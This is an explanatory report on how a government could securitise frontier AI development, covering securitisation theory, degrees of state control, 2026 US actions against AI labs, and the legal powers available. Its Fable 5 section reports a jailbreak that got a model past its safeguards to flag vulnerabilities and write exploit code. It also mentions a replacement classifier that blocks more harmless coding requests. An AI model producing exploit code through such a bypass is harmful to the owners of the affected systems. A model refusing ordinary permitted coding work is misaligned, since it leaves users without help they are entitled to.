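# Securitising AI development: what state control of frontier AI would require and how long it would take

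## What does it mean to securitise AI development?

To securitise an issue or a technology is to move it out of ordinary politics and commerce and into the domain of national security. In artificial intelligence, the term mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few private "frontier labs", including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems and still make most of the decisions about what to train, whom to hire, how well to guard the models and when to sell them. Securitising AI development means handing some or all of those decisions to defence departments, intelligence agencies and the officials who run export controls. In the most extreme case, the government would hold the models itself and direct the work on them.

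How long it would take to securitise AI development depends on what the government wants to take over. The word "securitise" alone does not make this clear, partly because it has two meanings.

### The theory and the looser usage

The older meaning comes from scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s their field was arguing over what "security" should cover. Traditionalists wanted to limit it to war and high politics, while others wanted to add issues such as the economy and the environment. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde kept the old idea that security is about survival and asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival.

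In their account, a securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, which they call the referent object, may be a state, an economy or a national identity. If an audience accepts the claim, emergency measures that would normally be out of bounds become legitimate. If the audience rejects it, the declaration is only a "securitising move". The declaration is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that perform an action when spoken, like "I do" at a wedding.

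This definition does not depend on how large the danger really is. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, uses road deaths as an example. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

The theory is weakest on the audience, because it is unclear who has to agree and how anyone would know that they had. Critics have called the concept radically underdeveloped, and *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the literature, suggests looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent actually empowers the actor. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was the one he needed. The enabling audience for AI depends on what the government wants. Officials need only the lab's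 agreement to see a model early, but they need Congress's approval to fund a state AI programme.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. It predicts that audiences will accept an abstract, remote threat more readily than one involving products they use, because nothing in their own experience contradicts it. It counts the US limits on chip exports, on Chinese investment in American AI and on visas for Chinese researchers as securitisation that has already succeeded.

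In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that the same thing is now happening to the models themselves, with the question of who may use them moving out of open politics. Her evidence includes changes of vocabulary, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute. More concretely, she notes that the threshold for which models the US government previews is classified, so outsiders cannot debate it.

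Official language had not moved that far a year earlier. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which words occur near one another in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections, and "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability", as it is when engineers talk about a product. In Chinese, the word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and its closest associate was "stability". The American sample includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, and ends before the events of 2026, so it is decent evidence of Washington's starting position but little evidence of its current one.

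Most people in AI policy use "securitisation" in a looser sense, without the theory. Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, set out this sense in March 2025 in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He treats securitisation as a spectrum, with aircraft carriers and the Manhattan Project at the most securitised end and energy production somewhere in the middle. At the other end are microelectronics, computers and the internet, which are mostly in private hands even though governments depend on them. AI becomes more securitised whenever its capabilities, or decisions about their development, spread or use, move from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world.

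Leicht admits that the term is fuzzy, but his definition is more useful for estimating how long securitisation would take, because it is much easier to observe who makes a decision than whether an audience has accepted that something is a threat. AI can also be securitised in one sense but not the other. A president can call AI a matter of national survival without changing who makes any of the decisions, and an agency can acquire a veto without anyone publicly declaring a threat.

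In 2025 Leicht thought securitisation was not inevitable. By the summer of 2026 he had changed his mind. He wrote in *Locked Down* that it will happen as small restrictions accumulate, each starting as overreach, softening under protest and then staying in force.

### What there is to control

A frontier lab has five main ingredients, and a government would need a different method for each.

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, so controlling them is largely a matter of guarding files.
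- Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A government can classify the documents and the code, but some of the knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it has already left the building.
- Computing power means data centres full of specialised chips. They are hard to hide, but they often belong to a cloud company and not to the lab, which brings in a third party. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, suggests that cloud providers could end up as quasi-regulators for this reason.
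- Staff can resign, and some of them are foreign nationals. A government can demand security clearances or restrict travel. Making researchers work for it would be conscription.
- Money comes largely from private investors who expect a return, and they may stop paying if the state takes charge.

Nationalisation, the transfer of a company to state ownership, would give a government legal title to the weights and any chips the company owns. It would not make the researchers stay or the investors keep investing. This is one reason to distinguish ownership from control. Another is that governments have often had one without the other. In 2009 the US government became the majority owner of General Motors but left its managers to run the company. In 2008 it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while private shareholders kept their shares.

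The Cairo Review makes the same distinction for AI. It focuses on who holds the systems, approves their release, controls access to them and has the final say on their use. It treats the seizure of a company as only the extreme end of a continuum.

### Five degrees of control

The possibilities form a rough ladder.

1. The first degree is visibility: the government can see what the labs are building but cannot stop them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is an example. It set up a framework in which developers can give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before release. As JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) stresses, the arrangement is voluntary.

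2. The second is the power to stop a release or attach conditions to it. Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, Kahn (2026) reported, had to switch them off for everyone.

3. At the third degree the government makes security measures compulsory and directs some of the work. Companies that sell to the Pentagon already live with a version of this, because their contracts oblige them to follow set cybersecurity practices and report breaches. For a frontier lab it might mean cleared researchers, guarded data centres and a classified line of development for defence. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026 was about the directing half. The company refused to let its models serve mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and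 the Pentagon did not accept that a supplier could rule out lawful uses.

4. The fourth is state custody. The government holds the models, decides who works on them and directs their development, whoever owns the company. No frontier lab is in this position. The nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project, in which private firms ran plants for the Army and the Army kept what they made.

5. The fifth is state ownership, in whole or in part. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, whose title makes its own position clear. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* would turn the two companies into publicly run national laboratories, but only if they fail financially.

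A government need not move through these degrees in order. The US went from the first degree to the second in ten days and had not made the third compulsory. Placing state ownership at the top is also a little misleading, since ownership does not automatically include custody. A state with half the shares and no say over the weights would have less of the control that matters for security than one with full custody and no shares. The case for ownership may also have nothing to do with security. The argument for national laboratories is about keeping a useful technology in public hands if its makers fail, so a state could reach the fifth degree with very little securitisation.

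The Cairo Review describes a similar progression in four stages: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and "hard" nationalisation. It has no separate stage for custody, which matters because a lab can do a lot of classified work for the government while still keeping its own weights and choosing its own staff. The government can take control of both without the lab changing owner, and doing so is a much larger step than adding another defence contract.

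### Soft nationalisation

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis named the stepwise version of this process "soft nationalisation". They thought the US government would most likely leave the labs in private ownership and apply one policy lever after another as its concerns grew. They were arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had forecast that the government would merge the leading labs into a single national project. Cheng and Katzke sorted the levers into thirteen groups, each running from mild to severe. For computing power, the levers range from a duty to report large clusters to public ownership of the data centres. For management, they range from government advisers in the boardroom to government-appointed executives.

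They saw total nationalisation, in which the state takes full ownership and control, as a last resort, mostly because of its drawbacks. American policymakers tend to credit competition between private firms for the country's lead in AI, and a merger would end that competition. Several of the labs also belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which have built their long-term plans around AI and would fight to keep it. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion at the time. Above all, a government that can get clearances, early access and a veto without buying a company has little left to gain from buying it. Even the most drastic of their three scenarios, set in 2035, stops well short of a general takeover. In it, an AI technique for designing vaccines turns out to make terrible bioweapons easy to produce, so the US government buys the one start-up responsible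 and bans the technique everywhere else.

This reasoning works best if officials keep thinking about AI roughly as they do about other industries. If they came to believe that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was close and would permanently settle the balance of power, share prices and lawsuits would seem minor, and the government would probably find a way around them. Cheng and Katzke accepted that total nationalisation was possible under the right circumstances. In discussion with critics, they replied that ownership would add little even then, and that politicians were unlikely to jump from ordinary regulation to a full takeover within a couple of months. They thought it at least as likely that government involvement would grow over two to five years. Two years later the US had reached the second degree, which fits their guess, but we can infer little from that about how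 fast the harder degrees would follow.

The term "soft nationalisation" is loose when applied to the mildest measures. Governments monitor most industries and buy from many of them, and nobody calls that nationalisation. Cheng and Katzke conceded this point for the milder forms of oversight. The term is also used in two different senses. Cheng and Katzke mean government control without ownership, whereas R Street Institute means equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which give the government ownership but little control.

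### Why "how long?" has several answers

The degrees take different amounts of time because they have different requirements. The first can begin with an agreement, but it is of little use until an agency has people who can test a frontier model. The second required a letter, which the US government sent three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The third requires someone to vet the staff and rebuild the data centres. Custody requires a government to bring weights, know-how, computing power, people and money under control together, so it takes as long as the slowest of the five. Ownership raises questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, which The Cairo Review expects would be difficult to resolve quickly.

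How long securitisation takes also depends on what counts as finished. Lead time is the time from deciding to obtain something to the day it works, and for AI the legal act may be the shortest part. A government could acquire custody of a model with a signature and still have no building where the weights would be safe from a foreign intelligence service.

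## How much control has the US government already taken, and how quickly?

By early December 2026 the US government had shown that it could keep a frontier model off the open market, having done so once by order and at least once by request. It had not taken custody of any lab's models or imposed compulsory security rules on the labs. Nearly all of this happened after February 2026, so the year's events show how long each step took. The last column of the table uses the ladder from the previous section, where the first degree of control is visibility, the second is a veto over releases, and the third is compulsory security or directed work.

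| Step | Trigger | Decision | Effect | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Anthropic refuses an "all lawful uses" contract term | 3 March | Removal order on 6 March, with up to 180 days to comply | None gained; a failed attempt at the third |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April | 2 June | Agencies finish the framework in early August | First, voluntary |
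| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon reports a way round Fable 5's safeguards | 12 June | Same evening; controls end on 30 June | Second, plus limits on foreign staff |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Government request to OpenAI | By 26 June | 26 June; clearance for a broad launch by 8 July | Second, by request |
| White House Accord | — | 29 September | Auditors due by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | First, voluntary |
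| NSA request on cryptography research | Labs report fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | Autumn; public on 3 December | Unclear | Third, by request |

None of these steps gave the government shares in a lab. Equity stakes, which Senator Sanders and others have floated, remained talk.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic was supplying the Pentagon with its Claude models on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to drop those restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth made a formal determination against Anthropic on 3 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over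 Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

No US business had received this label before. It stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and President Trump separately told every federal agency to drop Anthropic. But none of this gave the government control over the company. The Pentagon had wanted to decide what the model could be used for, but dropped it instead. The label may have worked better as a warning to other companies. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note.

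Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider federal ban on 26 March, 23 days after Hegseth's determination. In Washington, an appeals panel refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Contractors could still use Claude for anything except Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

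In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges disagreed about a factual question, whether Anthropic might sabotage its own model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" it would, while Lin found no articulable basis for thinking so, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

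Hegseth went from the demand to the supply chain risk label in a week, and the appeals court ruled on the label almost seven months later. The Pentagon apparently needed more than six months to remove one company's models from its own systems. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported three weeks later that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude.

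### From Mythos Preview to a voluntary review

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic held it back from general sale and consulted the security agencies about who should have it. Twelve US companies got it first, to find and patch flaws in their own systems, and about 40 more got it later.

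Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also reports that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecoms company and that Anthropic quickly did. So by the spring officials were already vetting the users of a frontier model, though no order or statute required Anthropic to comply. This looks like an early, voluntary version of the second degree, and it came before the executive order meant to establish the first.

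Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June, about two months after the Mythos announcement. It provides for a voluntary 30-day preview and for developers and officials to agree on "trusted partners" who get a model early, and it expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Agencies had until August to work out how the review would run. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of earlier work with the government on testing models before release.

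### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

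Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on Fable 5. With the right prompts, the model would point out vulnerabilities in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

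Accounts differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy happened to mention the problem on a call arranged for another purpose. A source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Axios also reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then held three calls with Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow and the guardrails sound. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models offline, citing a national security threat without describing it. Anthropic did not comply. It recorded receiving a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after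 Jassy's warning.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that nobody has to consult them about these letters. That is partly why the letters are quick. Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued within two weeks.

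The letter applied only to foreign nationals, but it covered them everywhere, including inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. This is because US law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so the only sure way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone.

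The department used a power over exports to get a recall at home, and it seems to have done so deliberately. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Amodei rang Lutnick that night, having realised that the models would have to come down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The government and Anthropic still disagree about whether the recall was justified. The government blames Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and he had refused, according to The Next Web (2026). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, had looked at Amazon's findings and that they felt they had "proof". Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's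 own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought it showed ordinary defensive work.

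Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It named the models it tested and an outside expert agreed with it, while the government has published nothing. But the officials were not necessarily unreasonable. They had about a day to decide, and Anthropic had spent two months explaining that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, because the growing list of Mythos users had damaged its trust in Anthropic.

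Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. CAISI and the NSA decided that the company's first changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable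 5 was available again the next day.

By then, Anthropic had promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint work. It is hard to tell whether the classifier or these promises led to the model's reopening. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were an odd reason for a worldwide recall, and the promises probably mattered a lot. This reading also fits a US official's remark to Axios that Anthropic had eventually understood that it needed to be on the government's side.

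### Voluntary in name

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had cleared the model for broad release. The restriction lasted about 12 days and, as far as the public record shows, required no legal instrument.

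In early August, the agencies finished the framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for, but they did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, in which he calls the result de facto licensing. He argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, although the executive order that set this up states that it creates no licence. The centre is a liberal think tank critical of this administration, but Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

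A lab can still refuse in theory. But an administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stray from the executive order's pathway. "Licensing" seems a fair word for models at that level. Labs with weaker models have more freedom, though their next release may reach the threshold.

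The latest step is gentler because it is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the companies signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Even with everyone willing, the plan allows three months to hire auditors and four to write standards. The auditors will work for the companies, so how much the government learns will depend on what the auditors are required to report to it.

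### Hours to stop, months to review?

Judging by these dates, it is roughly true that a government can stop a release in hours but needs months to build a standing review, though both claims need qualifying.

The "hours" figure comes from a single case with favourable conditions. Fable 5 ran on servers, so Anthropic could withdraw it from every user at once, which nobody can do with a model whose weights are publicly available. The NSA had reportedly wanted controls before the launch, so officials had already made part of the decision. Anthropic also obeyed the same evening. When it instead fought the government over the Pentagon's label, a judge froze part of the government's action within 23 days. The 90-minute ultimatum failed, and the models came down only after Lutnick sent a letter that News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes as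 threatening criminal and civil penalties.

The claim of "months" is better supported. Mythos Preview appeared in April, the executive order followed in June and the framework in August, so the government went from alarm to a written procedure in about four months. But officials did not need a written procedure to review a model. They reviewed Fable 5 in 18 days and GPT-5.6 in about 12, both well within the 30 days the executive order allows.

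The government managed this by improvising, which took a lot of effort. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office all joined the technical talks over Fable 5, and one of Axios' sources thought this was far more agencies than a single technical issue should need. OpenAI said the reviews it went through were not sustainable. It took hours to stop a model, two or three weeks to review one in a crisis, and several months to write a procedure for all of them. Nothing from 2026 shows how long it takes to make such a procedure work well, because outsiders cannot see the one that exists.

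### Control inside the labs

Most of these steps concerned finished models and who could use them. No published order limited what a lab could train, how much computing power it could use or what its American staff could do with a model before release. A lab could have kept its best system for internal use without any contact from the Commerce Department.

The letter of 12 June is a partial exception because it also restricted use of the models inside Anthropic. Employees who were foreign nationals lost access to the newest models for two weeks, while their American colleagues kept it. This part of the order may also be the most legally defensible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a customer's prompt counts as releasing technology to that customer, but argues that access to the model weights probably does.

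The NSA's request about cryptography went further, because it concerned research that the labs had not released. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). This request belongs at the third degree of control, because an agency that chooses which topics a lab studies and how many people study them is directing the work.

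So far, though, this is only a request, and the labs may not have agreed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December, though they said they had restricted access to their findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and traces it to private conversations in the summer. In his account, at least three labs, including Google, told officials they were getting closer to breaking encryption much faster than expected. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

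VandeHei also reported that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, according to a copy of the article that interstice (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong. If that is true, the timings above would change, because the government has used its veto more often than the public record shows, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are only the cases that outsiders heard about. The agency may also soon go beyond requests. On 7 December, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agency was considering limits on AI-assisted cryptography work.

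## Which legal powers could a government use, and how soon would they bite?

The US government has several laws that let it restrict who uses a frontier model, and it can invoke most of them within days. It has no law written for taking over a lab. The closest is a 1948 provision about factories that refuse to fill military orders, and it is unclear whether that covers software. A president who wanted custody of a lab's models would have to rely on a broad reading of that provision, wait for Congress, or act without a statute. President Truman seized the steel mills without a statute in 1952, and the Supreme Court stopped him within eight weeks.

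The times in the table cover only the legal act. The last column is an estimate where no court has heard a similar case.

| Power | What the government gets | Time to invoke | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A veto over foreigners' access | Hours | Hard to challenge |
| Emergency economic powers | A block on dealings with foreigners | Days | TikTok won an injunction after 52 days |
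| Defense Production Act | First place in the queue, and information | Days to weeks | Untested on AI models |
| Seizure after a refused defence order | Possession of a plant | Weeks, because the refusal must come first | Probably an injunction fight within days |
| Invention secrecy order | Silence about a patent application | Weeks | Usually a claim for money afterwards |
| Classification | Secrecy for the government's own information | At once | Judges usually defer |
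| Supply-chain-risk label | Exclusion of a company from contracts | About a week | Almost seven months to an appeal ruling |
| Eminent domain | Land and buildings | A day, once Congress has authorised it | Years, but mostly about the price |

### Powers over access and dealings

Export controls are the quickest power to use, as the Fable 5 order showed. They are also hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A company has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. The controls apply to a lab's foreign staff inside the United States, but they do not stop American employees from working on a model in an American data centre, and they generally do not cover software or research that is already public. A lab could therefore keep training any model it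 wanted if it gave up its foreign customers and staff.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could stop a foreign fund from investing in a lab, or a foreign company from renting the lab's computers, but he could not use the act to control an American lab's business with Americans. Congress also excluded "informational materials" from the act, which could complicate its use against AI models whose output is mostly text. President Trump signed an order against the video app TikTok on 6 August 2020, but on 27 September a judge relying on that exclusion blocked the ban on new downloads, hours before it was due to start.

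A legally doubtful use of the act can last much longer if judges leave it in place while they consider the case. Trump began imposing tariffs under the act in February 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled only in February 2026 that it does not allow any tariffs, a long delay given how quickly AI develops.

The supply-chain-risk label is weaker still. As the Anthropic case showed, a company given the label can lose its defence business, but the label gives officials no control over what the company builds.

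### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law, comes up in most discussions of nationalising AI, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. It lets the government require companies to prioritise its orders, fund production, and require companies to provide information.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first when he thinks national defence needs it. The government could use this to get a lab's services or a cloud company's chips ahead of other customers. To divert a scarce material from the civilian market, the president must also find that it is essential to defence and that the need can't be met otherwise without serious disruption. Title III lets the government fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies.

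A president can invoke the Defense Production Act with little more than a signature. Trump did so for munitions and supply chains in a memorandum to his defence secretary on 11 June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Companies then normally have ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a priority order, or much less in some emergencies.

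It is much less clear that the government could use a priority order to make a lab change its model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can usually turn down an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A lab supplies the models it already sells, but that may not cover a version retrained to drop its refusals. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier-lab engineer, also points to a practical difficulty: the refusals can be part of the weights, and the government cannot specify precisely what a retrained model should be like. He disclaims any legal expertise and thinks a determined government would get its way in the end. That may be right, but it would probably take a court fight, and the model the government wanted could be out of date by then.

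The information power is easier to use on AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review recounts. It is the simplest way to require visibility, the first degree of control.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) no longer permits seizure. Its original Title II let the president requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

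Most of what remains is also close to expiring. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September and again to 11 December in a stopgap funding law, described in the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. If the act lapses again, the government cannot use it to issue new priority orders, although the law firm Haynes Boone notes that existing contracts and obligations under it continue. A few sections are permanent, including those on voluntary agreements with industry and on reviewing foreign investment.

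Congress might renew the Defense Production Act for longer but narrow its powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The restriction would do little to stop a president willing to declare emergencies, but it would give a lab's lawyers another ground for challenging an order.

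### Taking over a plant, or buying it

The strongest seizure power still in force is 50 U.S.C. 3816, part of the Selective Service Act of 1948. It covers only articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the president decides that national security requires prompt delivery, an agency can place an order under this power. If the company refuses, or fails to deliver on time, the president can take immediate possession of the plant and run it to fill the order. The government must pay fair compensation, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to three years in prison.

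This provision suits goods such as steel plate much better than it suits language models. The government would have to persuade a court that model weights are an "article" and that a general-purpose model sold to millions of customers could be bought exclusively for the armed forces. Its case would be stronger if it had ordered a special military version. Even then, the power covers only producing what was ordered, and using it to direct the lab's research for years would be hard to justify.

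Eminent domain is the state's power to take private property for public use if it pays for it. Federal officials can use it only where Congress has authorised the acquisition, and the general condemnation laws cover land and buildings. Under a 1931 law, the government can get title to these the same day it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price, and any dispute over the price is settled later. It could take a data centre this way. There is no general equivalent for a company, its software or its trade secrets. The government can use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, and the owner can only sue for payment, but that right would not give the government a copy of weights that the lab keeps on its own servers.

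### Secrecy

Patent secrecy orders give a government limited power over what AI labs disclose. If a defence agency thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime and is renewable, and several thousand are in force. But the orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, and labs tend to keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them.

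Ordinary classification has a similar gap, because the executive order that governs it covers only information the government owns, controls or has commissioned. Officials can so classify their own tests of a model and any work a lab does for them, but they cannot simply classify what a lab discovers with its own money.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes certain information secret no matter who produces it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest the act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They think courts would expect Congress to grant such a power explicitly, under the "major questions doctrine". Under this doctrine, judges doubt that an old or vague statute gives an agency power over something of great economic or political importance. The doctrine would also threaten most attempts to stretch the laws above.

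### The steel seizure of 1952

During the Korean War, Truman tried to seize steel mills without a statute. The steelworkers' union wanted higher wages, the companies wanted the government to let them raise prices, and a strike was due on 9 April 1952. Truman feared that a strike would cut off weapons for the troops, so on the evening of 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again on 21 April, but Congress took no action.

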